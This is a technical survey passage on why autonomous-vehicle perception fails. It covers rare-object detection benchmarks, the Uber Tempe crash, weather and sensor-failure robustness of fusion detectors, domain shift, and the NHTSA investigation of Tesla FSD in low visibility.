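CenterPoint's average precision was only 0.1 for children and strollers. A child reported as an adult also counts as an error, so the low score does not mean that CenterPoint missed nearly all of these objects. Rare objects were most often mistaken for the most common class in their group, which is usually much less serious for a self-driving car than missing them.

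Ma and colleagues' late-fusion method runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and matches their boxes in the image. If the two disagree on the class, it keeps the lidar's box and the camera's class. The camera detector, Co-DINO, needs only 2D boxes for training, which take less work to draw and are available for many more kinds of object. In the last row of the table, the labelled 2D boxes replace Co-DINO's output. The large improvement suggests that the lidar detector had located most of the rare objects but misclassified them, although perfect camera boxes also remove many false detections. The method deletes any camera detection without a lidar match, so it cannot recover an object that the lidar detector missed.

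### CODA and objects without a class

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on objects mostly outside their class lists. Its dataset contains 1,500 road scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers, cones and barriers. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes that ordinary driving datasets did not cover at the time. To be included, an object had to be blocking a possible path of the car or about to block one.

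Most of the scenes came from a collection of a million scenes. A program grouped the lidar points into clusters, then removed those that looked like buildings, plants or other background and those that an existing detector recognised. This left about 10% of the scenes for people to check, and they kept 1,057.

The best detector had an average recall of 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on images from its own dataset. These figures average over several IoU thresholds. At 0.5 alone, the detector found 23.2% of the CODA objects. Objects counted as found even if the detector named them incorrectly. ORE, a detector designed to report unknown objects, had an average recall of 8.3% overall and 3.4% on the new classes.

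The test is deliberately hard because the selection removed many objects that a good detector could find. It is also from 2022, and most of its objects are cones and barriers, which are now standard classes in some datasets.

Recall alone can also favour detectors that report too many boxes. RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN were trained on the same data, and RetinaNet had the higher average recall, 11.9% compared with 8.3%, but it reported 86 boxes per image while Cascade R-CNN reported 21. When Li, Chen and colleagues limited each detector to ten boxes per image, average recall was 5.4% for RetinaNet and 5.5% for Cascade R-CNN.

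The program that searched for candidates did better than the detectors. On the part of CODA from KITTI, whose objects it had not helped to select, it found 44.9% of large objects at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 8.3% for the detector Faster R-CNN. Like occupancy prediction, it finds solid objects without first classifying them. But it removes points near the ground, so it can miss flat debris.

### The crash in Tempe

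On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
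| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected the woman first, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its class list included both pedestrians and bicycles, so the unfamiliar part was probably the combination of the two, seen from the side and away from a crosswalk.

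Every time the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions were the best evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. If each position measurement has a typical error of 0.1 m, a speed estimate from two measurements 0.1 seconds apart has an error of about 1.4 m/s, which is about walking speed. If the measurements are one second apart, the error falls to about 0.14 m/s. Each time the system discarded the earlier positions, it again could not tell a walking person from a stationary object.

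The sensors worked. The perception fault was therefore that the system classified the object wrongly and kept changing the class. A wrong class alone did not have to cause a crash, because the car was about 48 m away 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 m to stop within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

Several design decisions turned the perception fault into a collision:

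- The system treated objects of class "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
- It assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.
- When it recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms.
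- If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system only slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

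Human supervision of the car also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent 34% of the driving time before the crash looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, rarely checking on the remaining one, and having an inadequate safety culture.

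After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes and to brake hard even when it cannot avoid a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking available and brought back the second operator. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Keeping the tracking history helps with any unfamiliar object, since a tracker can measure an object's movement without identifying it.

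### Measuring unfamiliarity

A network could also report that an input is unlike its training data. The simplest scores use information that the softmax discards. The highest logit was 12 for the truck in the earlier example and only 4 for the wardrobe, so a threshold of 8 would separate them. The energy score uses all the logits:

$$E = -\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A higher value of this score means a less familiar object: the truck scores −12.1 and the wardrobe −4.1. Both scores fail if an unfamiliar object produces a high logit, as the chair misclassified as an "other vehicle" did.

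Calibration does not solve this problem. A common method divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on test data. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability for both the truck and the wardrobe from 0.92 to 0.67. Calibration can correct a detector's average overconfidence on familiar objects, but the data used to choose the temperature contain no wardrobes. Ma and colleagues adjust a temperature for each class to make camera and lidar scores comparable, and note that the results are not meant as true probabilities.

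An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. If they disagree about an object, it may be unfamiliar. An ensemble requires more computation than a single network, and it gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake.

For the STU dataset, Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards on quiet roads and recorded them with a 128-beam lidar. They also included two recordings of objects found on public roads. Only a few dozen of the about 100,000 points in a scan belong to the unfamiliar objects. Nekrasov and colleagues tested several standard scores, and Li, Xiang and colleagues later tested their own method, Neural Distribution Prior (NDP), on the same data.

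| Method | Normal points flagged | Objects found | Reported objects that were real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated runs with random parts switched off | 82.4% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Highest logit | 81.5% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
| Extra class for unlabelled things | 78.6% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 58.1% | 16.8% | 7.6% |
| NDP | 3.3% | 25.6% | 40% |

The first column gives the share of normal points flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The last column follows from the published recall $R$ and F1 score, using $1/P = 2/F_1 - 1/R$, where $P$ is precision. For NDP, $1/P$ is 2/0.313 − 1/0.256, so $P$ is 0.40.

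NDP trains on artificial examples. It raises patches of road in ordinary lidar scans into irregular bumps and labels them as unfamiliar. The network also has a second output for each class, which learns to respond to things outside the known classes. The score compares the two sets of outputs:

$$S = w\,\log\frac{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{z}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{z}}$$

If the known-class outputs add up to 60 and the other outputs to 540, the logarithm is log 10, or 2.3. If the other outputs add up to only 0.6, the logarithm is 0.01. The learned weight $w$ corrects for common classes, such as road, that would otherwise distort the scores. NDP hardly affected the recognition of known classes.

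NDP mainly reduces false alarms. It found no more objects than the highest-logit score did, but it produced 1.5 false objects for each real one, compared with about 90 for the highest-logit score. An object counts as found only if the flagged points match its labelled points with an IoU above 0.5, so some of the missed objects still had some of their points flagged. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar points remains impractical even with NDP, because it would also flag about 3,300 normal points, or 3.3% of a scan.

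### Braking for objects that are not there

Braking for every suspicious cluster of points would also be dangerous, because phantom braking (braking for an object that is absent or harmless) can cause a rear-end collision. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

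If $p$ is the probability that an object is real and in the way, braking has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of braking for nothing and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of not braking for a real object. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the car should brake at any probability above 0.1%. This rule needs a reliable value of $p$, which is exactly what a detector lacks for unfamiliar objects.

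Low error rates can also produce frequent false alarms. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour, so a false alarm in one of every 10,000 scans would mean 3.6 an hour. Waiting for several scans to agree does not remove lasting errors, such as steam that looks solid in every scan. A car moving at 20 m/s also travels 2 m during each tenth of a second of waiting, and Uber's car travelled about 20 m during its one-second delay.

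Early detection makes false alarms less disruptive, because the car can respond gently. When the radar first detected the woman in Tempe, the car was about 108 m away. Braking at 2 m/s², which a following driver can easily match, would have stopped it in about 98 m. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only emergency braking could still have made much difference.

### Detectors that accept words

An open-vocabulary detector takes class names as text instead of using a fixed list of classes. It turns each image region and each class name into a list of numbers and reports the names that best match each region, so an engineer can add a class by typing its name. This works well for rare objects that someone has thought to name. In the late-fusion tests on nuScenes, the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO reached 26.0 mAP on the rarest classes, while Co-DINO, which uses a fixed list, reached 29.2.

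Objects are harder to detect when the network isn't given their names. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) inserted about 670 different 3D models of objects into real Waymo recordings from five cameras. They gave five open-vocabulary networks the names of the known classes and general terms such as "obstacle", "debris" and "road hazard". They measured performance by panoptic quality, which is the F1 score for finding objects multiplied by how well the predicted outlines match the true ones, with a maximum of 100.

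For unknown objects, four of the five networks scored 1.0 or less. The networks tend to discard regions that match none of the classes, or cannot locate an object from a term as vague as "obstacle". The fifth, ODISE, scored 30.9, but its score varied widely with the choice of words. On a second set of objects it scored 23.6. Mohan and colleagues attribute the drop to the first set having more recognisable names. PoDS, which is trained specifically to find unknown objects, scored 34.6 and 31.1 on the two sets. It also did much better than ODISE on known classes, for which it had been trained on Waymo data.

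The inserted objects never move, and their lighting and overlap with other objects are not always realistic, so results on real debris could differ. The tracking problem from Tempe also remained difficult in these tests. Even given perfect outlines, a tracker scored only 61.6 out of 100 for keeping the identities of unknown objects consistent over time and across cameras.

Vision-language models are trained on far more kinds of object than any driving dataset contains, and some also plan the car's path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects 4,021 recordings of rare situations from Waymo's cars, including animals and furniture on the road, and sets aside 1,505 of them for testing driving models. Human raters score three possible paths for each test situation, and a model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. Raters start each path at 10 points and deduct 2 for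 each safety, legal or reaction-time fault and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A model never scores below 4, even if it turns the wrong way.

Poutine, a vision-language model tuned with GRPO using this score as the reward, reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which used GRPO but rewarded staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56. HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, reached 7.74. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward should match the evaluation, but the models also differ in their training data. The score does not show whether a model detected the rare object or only chose a cautious path.

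Used as a reward, this score would also penalise phantom braking. If a safety fault loses 2 points and unnecessary braking loses 1, braking gives a better expected score only when the probability of a real hazard is above 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. A policy that maximised the score on these deductions alone would not brake for a pedestrian it considered 30% likely to be there. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together, but a reward for real driving would need a much larger penalty for hitting someone.

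### Searching fleet data for rare cases

The most direct remedy for a rare class is to collect more examples. Xu and colleagues used automatic rules to search 6.39 million miles of driving for situations such as a large box in the car's path or a cyclist losing control. The search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of the results. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to search its recordings for specific rare objects.

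This method can turn an unfamiliar object into a familiar one, but it can still miss some objects. The rules depend on automatic labels from detection and tracking networks. If those networks also missed an object, the rules can select the scene only through something else, such as sudden braking. A search with Gemini can miss objects too, because it finds only what someone thought to look for.

Some events are also too rare for even a large fleet to record often. An event that happens once per million miles should appear about six times in 6.39 million miles, which is very little data for training a network. If an event happens once per 10 million miles, the chance of never recording it over the same distance is $e^{-0.639}$, or 53%. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

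## Bad weather, glare, sensor faults and new places

Driving detectors learn from thousands of examples of cars and pedestrians, mostly recorded by clean, working sensors in a few cities. Fog, low sun, mud on a lens or a different lidar changes the sensor data, so even an ordinary pedestrian can become an out-of-distribution input. In the worst case, the sensors don't record the pedestrian at all.

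### What weather and light do to each sensor

Fog droplets are about a hundredth of a millimetre across, roughly ten times the wavelength of lidar light, so they scatter it strongly. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. The energy that returns from an object at distance $R$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\rho}{R^2}\,e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectance of the surface and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the fog removes light. If people can see about 100 m, $\alpha$ is roughly 0.03 per metre. A car 50 m away then returns $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the energy it would return in clear air, and a car 100 m away returns 0.25%. If the return is weaker than the receiver's noise, the lidar records no point.

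Some of the scattered light also comes back to the sensor, which may record it as a point in mid-air. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists both effects among the ways weather damages lidar data. Falling snow and the spray behind a truck can produce clusters of false points, and dense smoke can look like a solid surface and hide what is behind it.

Fog reduces the contrast of a camera image. Light from the object crosses the fog only once, so at 50 m about $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, of the contrast remains.

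Glare degrades camera images in two ways. First, each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and the sun is hundreds of thousands of times brighter than a sunlit road, so pixels that face it fill up and all record the same maximum value. Later processing cannot recover detail from those pixels. Second, stray light inside the lens or from dirt on the windscreen brightens the rest of the image, which lowers contrast. For example, if a pedestrian has a brightness of 50 and the background 150, the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 100/200 = 0.5. If stray light adds 900 to both, the contrast falls to 100/2,000 = 0.05.

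Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog, dust and smoke barely affect it. Heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat and adds unwanted echoes. But the long wavelength limits how finely a radar can separate directions. The smallest angle it can separate, in radians, is about the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 cm wide, this is 0.04 radians, or 2 m at a distance of 50 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it. To separate directions 0.1° apart, the antenna would have to be more than 2 m wide. Guard rails and tunnel walls also cause unwanted echoes, including reflections that look like objects where there are none.

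### The 2023 benchmark

Recordings from real bad weather usually come from different cities, cars and sensors than the training data, so they are a poor test of the effect of the weather itself. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, therefore added 27 kinds of simulated corruption to ordinary recordings, each at five levels of severity, and tested 24 detectors. The table gives mAP on nuScenes for one detector of each type, averaged over the five levels.

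| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original data | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 64.4 |
| Part of the lidar's view blocked | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Errors in motion compensation | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |
| Average over all corruptions tested | 49.8 | 22.8 | 61.0 |

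The camera detector lost 45% of its score on average, the lidar detector 16% and the fusion detector 11%. These averages give only a rough ranking because they cover different sets of corruptions. Camera noise, for example, doesn't affect a lidar detector.

Errors in motion compensation harmed detection more than any weather did. A lidar that turns 20 times a second needs 50 ms for one sweep, and a car at 20 m/s travels 1 m in that time. Software therefore shifts the points to where they would be if the lidar had recorded them all from one position. Small errors in the car's estimated movement smear the objects, and training data rarely contains such errors.

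BEVFormer's score did not drop in the sunlight row, which is suspicious because glare is a recurring condition in real crashes of camera-only cars. The simulated glare was probably much milder than a low sun that saturates the sensor.

On KITTI, adding a camera made detection worse in bad weather. PV-RCNN, a lidar detector, fell from 84.4 to 52.4 in snow and 79.5 in fog. Focals Conv, which also uses a camera, started slightly higher at 85.9 but fell to 34.8 in snow and 44.6 in fog. Weather damages both inputs, and *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) makes the same point about rain. Dong and colleagues suspect that detectors coped better on nuScenes because its training data already include rain. They also varied the training data artificially in several ways, but this hardly helped.

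Newer detectors have improved, but not on everything. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that a light version of its camera-lidar detector lost 6.7 points of mAP over the same kinds of corruption, compared with 7.4 for BEVFusion in 2023. In bad weather it lost less than 3 points, while BEVFusion lost an average of 6.6.

Test results support keeping lidar alongside radar, even in bad weather. In *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to the camera-radar detector CRN raised its bird's-eye-view average precision in adverse weather from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to detectors that already had lidar and radar always helped in normal weather, but results varied in bad weather. One detector's 3D average precision fell in five of seven weather conditions. Snow or water covering part of the image acts as noise, and the network has to learn when to disregard it.

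### When a fused network loses a sensor

If the lidar fails on a car that also has cameras, the car should still detect objects as well as a camera-only car, but many fusion networks perform worse than that. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on nuScenes-R, a version of the nuScenes dataset with simulated sensor failures. The table gives their mean average precision (mAP).

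| Detector | All its sensors | No lidar | Lidar covers 120° ahead | No cameras |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DETR3D (cameras) | 34.9 | – | – | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 56.2 | 0.0 | 15.7 | – |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 58.8 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, even though all six of its cameras were working. DETR3D, an older and simpler network, scored 34.9 with cameras alone. In the third column, where lidar covered only a third of the circle around the car, BEVFusion kept about a third of its score, so its cameras apparently contributed very little in the other two thirds.

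This dependence arises during training. Suppose the raw score for a car is the lidar evidence plus the camera evidence minus 3, and that after training the lidar contributes 5 and the camera 1. The score is then 3, which the sigmoid function converts to a confidence of 0.95. Without the camera, the score is 2 and the confidence 0.88. Without lidar, the score is −2 and the confidence 0.12, below almost any detection threshold. Further training does little to increase the camera's contribution, because the gradient is proportional to the remaining error, which is only 0.05 when both sensors work.

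A second cause is the shared grid. The layers after fusion have learned from lidar features of a certain size and pattern. If these features are suddenly all zero, the combined input is unlike anything in training, and the layers no longer process even the valid camera features correctly.

The simplest remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. When the lidar is missing, the error in the example above is 0.88 instead of 0.05, so training increases the camera's share. CMT was trained this way and kept more than half of its mAP without lidar, while BEVFusion kept almost none. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) distinguishes such training from changes to the network and adds a small correction after fusion.

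Park and colleagues changed the network by giving their detector, MoME, three decoders, one for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. A router uses the features around each possible object to choose a decoder for it. The decoders' confidence scores are not comparable, so running all three and keeping the highest-scoring box, though easier, could select a poor box from the damaged sensor. Because the router chooses separately for each object, it can use lidar for a car ahead and cameras for a cyclist on the side where the lidar is blocked. MoME beat CMT by 4.2 points without lidar and by 6.7 points when lidar covered only 120°.

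Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, fitted existing detectors with a fallback that turns camera images into bird's-eye-view features without any help from lidar. They trained this part first, before the network had lidar to lean on. A router then mixes two sets of camera features:

$$F = \alpha F_{\text{lidar-guided}} + (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{camera only}}$$

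The method sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 from statistics of the lidar features. Without lidar, the original detectors scored 0.0, while the modified ones scored up to 34.7, about the same as DETR3D, a modest camera-only system. A car driving at a speed suited to its full set of sensors would therefore still have to slow down if the lidar failed.

Software can easily notice when a sensor stops sending data, but bent mounts, dirty lenses and delayed images are harder to detect because the data look normal. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that fusing data from a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one working sensor alone. Sensor failures and drifting calibration lowered the panoptic quality of leading networks by 5 to 16 points in a task related to detection, in which the network assigns every 3D point to a class and an object. Under sensor failure, a network that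 estimated the reliability of its inputs lost 1.2 points, while the comparison network lost about 5.

Spatial calibration errors harm some designs much more than others. A camera turned by 1° shifts everything 50 m away by 0.87 m. In tests by Dong and colleagues, misalignment between camera and lidar cut the score of Focals Conv on KITTI from 85.9 to 43.0. It hardly changed BEVFusion's score on nuScenes, perhaps because small shifts matter less on a coarse grid than when the network attaches image features to individual lidar points. BEVFusion was more sensitive to delay, and its score fell from 68.5 to 49.0 when one sensor delivered an old frame.

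People can also disturb sensors on purpose. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark for camera-lidar detectors, notes that carefully chosen changes to the input can cause inaccurate or false detections, and in such tests researchers have made detectors miss real objects and report ones that don't exist. An attacker looks for the input that does the most harm, so a good average over random corruptions is weak evidence of resistance to attack. A second sensor makes interference harder only if the network can still detect objects when the first one is wrong, and the figures for BEVFusion show that adding a sensor does not guarantee this.

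### New countries and new sensor layouts

A detector can also fail in perfect weather with working sensors if it is used in a different place from where it was trained. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, using KITTI, which comes from Germany, and four datasets from American companies. Accuracy fell sharply, mainly because cars in the American data are bigger.

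A worked example shows how much this matters for the score. Suppose a detector has learned that cars are 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and it meets one that measures 4.7 by 1.9 by 1.7 m. Even if the predicted box lies entirely inside the true one, its IoU is

$$\frac{3.9 \times 1.6 \times 1.5}{4.7 \times 1.9 \times 1.7} = 0.62$$

This falls below KITTI's threshold of 0.7, although the detector has found the car. Wang, Chen and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy using only the average size of cars in the new place. In one version, they resized the labelled cars and their lidar points in the training data, then trained the detector further.

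The experiments with DRIFT, the lidar detector tuned by rewards, fit this explanation. On the Lyft data, the detector trained on KITTI's labels scored lower than the one trained on Lyft's own labels, and the gap was about twice as many points at an IoU threshold of 0.7 as at 0.5. Many road users that count as missed at 0.7 were detected, but with inaccurate boxes. The gap at 0.5 is still large, though, and wrong box sizes alone should cause few failures at that threshold, so the KITTI-trained detector also failed to detect some road users.

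Later methods also adapt to the new place without human labels. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) first trains a detector on cars scaled to random sizes, then uses it to label recordings from the new place and retrains it on the boxes with higher confidence scores. Retraining can correct the detector's errors, but it can also reinforce them. For example, if the detector never finds a local type of vehicle, retraining treats that vehicle as background.

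A different lidar changes the data even on the same street. Park and colleagues simulated a sparser lidar by keeping only four of the 32 beams, and CenterPoint's mAP fell from 56.2 to 20.9. BEVFusion and CMT also use cameras, which made up for part of the loss. BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 46.4 and CMT from 70.3 to 54.9. Retraining for four beams would recover some of the remaining loss, but it would not help detect pedestrians in the gaps between beams.

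Cameras have a similar problem with focal length. If a network learned to estimate distance from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the carmaker fits one with 1,200, every object appears 20% larger, and a pedestrian 30 m away seems to be 25 m away. Giving the network the focal length as an input helps if the training data include several focal lengths. A manufacturer whose models have different camera positions faces this problem within its own range.

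### The Tesla low-visibility investigation

The most detailed public record of poor visibility on real roads comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while a human supervises. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system.

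NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crash reports. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then it had counted nine crashes, one fatal, and was examining six more incidents. Ordinary conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust had reduced visibility. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before the crash.

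Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the detector therefore failed together, as one would expect if both depend on the same images.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

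Nine crashes in 3.2 million cars is not enough information to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The distance these cars have driven in fog or glare is also not public. The figures describe FSD with a human ready to intervene, who may have prevented other crashes.

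In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes. The document is not public, and its title alone is not evidence that Tesla found radar to be safer.

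NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between an obstruction's first appearance, its recognition, the alert and the handover to the driver. It wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla had until August 12 to respond.

The case had produced no announced recall by early December. 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, a Chinese motoring article dated December 5, still treated it as under way and mentioned neither a recall nor a closure. The article is weak evidence because an AI program wrote it from public information, but it fits the usual timetable. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an Engineering Analysis typically takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

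### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defends using only cameras by arguing that a second sensor can add more confusion than information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that vision alone would be safer than vision and radar.

This argument has some support. A car that relies on a conventional radar will sometimes brake for a sign above the road. Tests in *RAF* and *Perception Beyond the Visible* also show that a bad input can make a fused result worse. Cameras are also cheap, and a company with millions of cars on the road can collect far more images than its rivals.

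But those tests compare a network that relies on a damaged sensor with one that lacks that sensor. MoME and the reliability estimates show that better fusion removes much of the harm. In the crashes NHTSA is investigating, the cameras could no longer see the road and the car had no other way to detect what was ahead, so there was also no disagreement between sensors to resolve. InsideEVs makes the same objection when it points to the lack of redundancy.

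Musk partly conceded the point in the same messages, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, says high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. It also says Tesla engineers reportedly warned against removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

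Better networks may find the objects that are missed in glare and fog, but only if the camera images still contain them. According to NHTSA, Tesla has said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. Working from finer raw measurements could plausibly help with stray light, which leaves a little contrast, but not with saturated pixels or with objects whose contrast in fog is below the noise. In those cases the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

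### Smoke at a fire scene

A car run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, failed in smoke even though the company's driverless cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the empty car came upon heavy smoke on June 20, 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene that had no cones around it. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it as it reversed out. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that this happened in Las Vegas.

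Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Nobody was hurt, and the company found no similar events. It released new software on July 15, less than four weeks after the incident. The cause field in the filing is blank, so it is unclear whether the sensors failed to register the smoke, the network failed to identify it or the planner had no suitable response.

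Smoke is both an obstruction and a sign of danger. Radar can detect a parked fire engine through it, but a hose on the ground or a firefighter next to the engine is much harder to detect. A human driver would stay away from the smoke even without seeing any of them. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US auto safety official had warned the previous week of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

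### Detecting that the car cannot see

A blinded detector and an empty road can produce exactly the same output, which is a list with no objects. The planner needs to know which of the two it has. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead in 1% of cases. If the detector misses 5% of obstacles, an empty list leaves a probability of

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99} \approx 0.05\%$$

that something is there. If glare raises the miss rate to 80%, the same empty list leaves 0.8%, which is 16 times as much. A planner without a monitor continues to drive as if the first figure applied.

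The monitor can check simple properties of the image, such as the share of saturated pixels, or it can be a network trained on examples of fog, glare and dirt. The monitor can also compare sensors. If the lidar returns hundreds of points from a truck that the cameras do not show, at least one sensor has a problem.

A trained monitor is a classifier, so it can fail on conditions that were rare in its training data. In its July request, NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it used to train and test two versions of its "Vision Failsafe", and how often each version was right and wrong. Electrek reports that FSD sometimes does not detect condensation between a camera's lens and its cover. The driver cannot see it either without opening the camera view. The routers in fusion networks cannot replace a monitor. Zhang and colleagues caution that their $\alpha$ is only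 a setting that improves detection, not a calibrated measure of whether the lidar is reliable.

False alarms are the second problem. Suppose visibility is too poor for the system 0.1% of the time, and the monitor detects 90% of those moments but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal ones. Over 100 hours of driving, it would give correct warnings for 324 seconds and false ones for almost 3,600. Only about one in 12 seconds of warning would be correct, and drivers would soon ignore it. Raising the alarm threshold makes each warning more likely to be correct, but the monitor then misses more dangerous moments. NHTSA has asked Tesla which changes it made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

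A correct warning can still come too late. If the car can detect obstacles up to a distance $d$, it can stop in time only if

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

where $v$ is its speed, $a$ its braking and $t$ the delay before braking starts. With $d$ = 50 m, braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the limit is 78 km/h. If a human first has to notice an alert, look up and react, and this takes 2.5 seconds, the limit is 49 km/h. Handing over to the driver at motorway speed is therefore no solution to sudden fog unless the car also begins to slow down at once. A yellow symbol without a sound makes the delay longer still.

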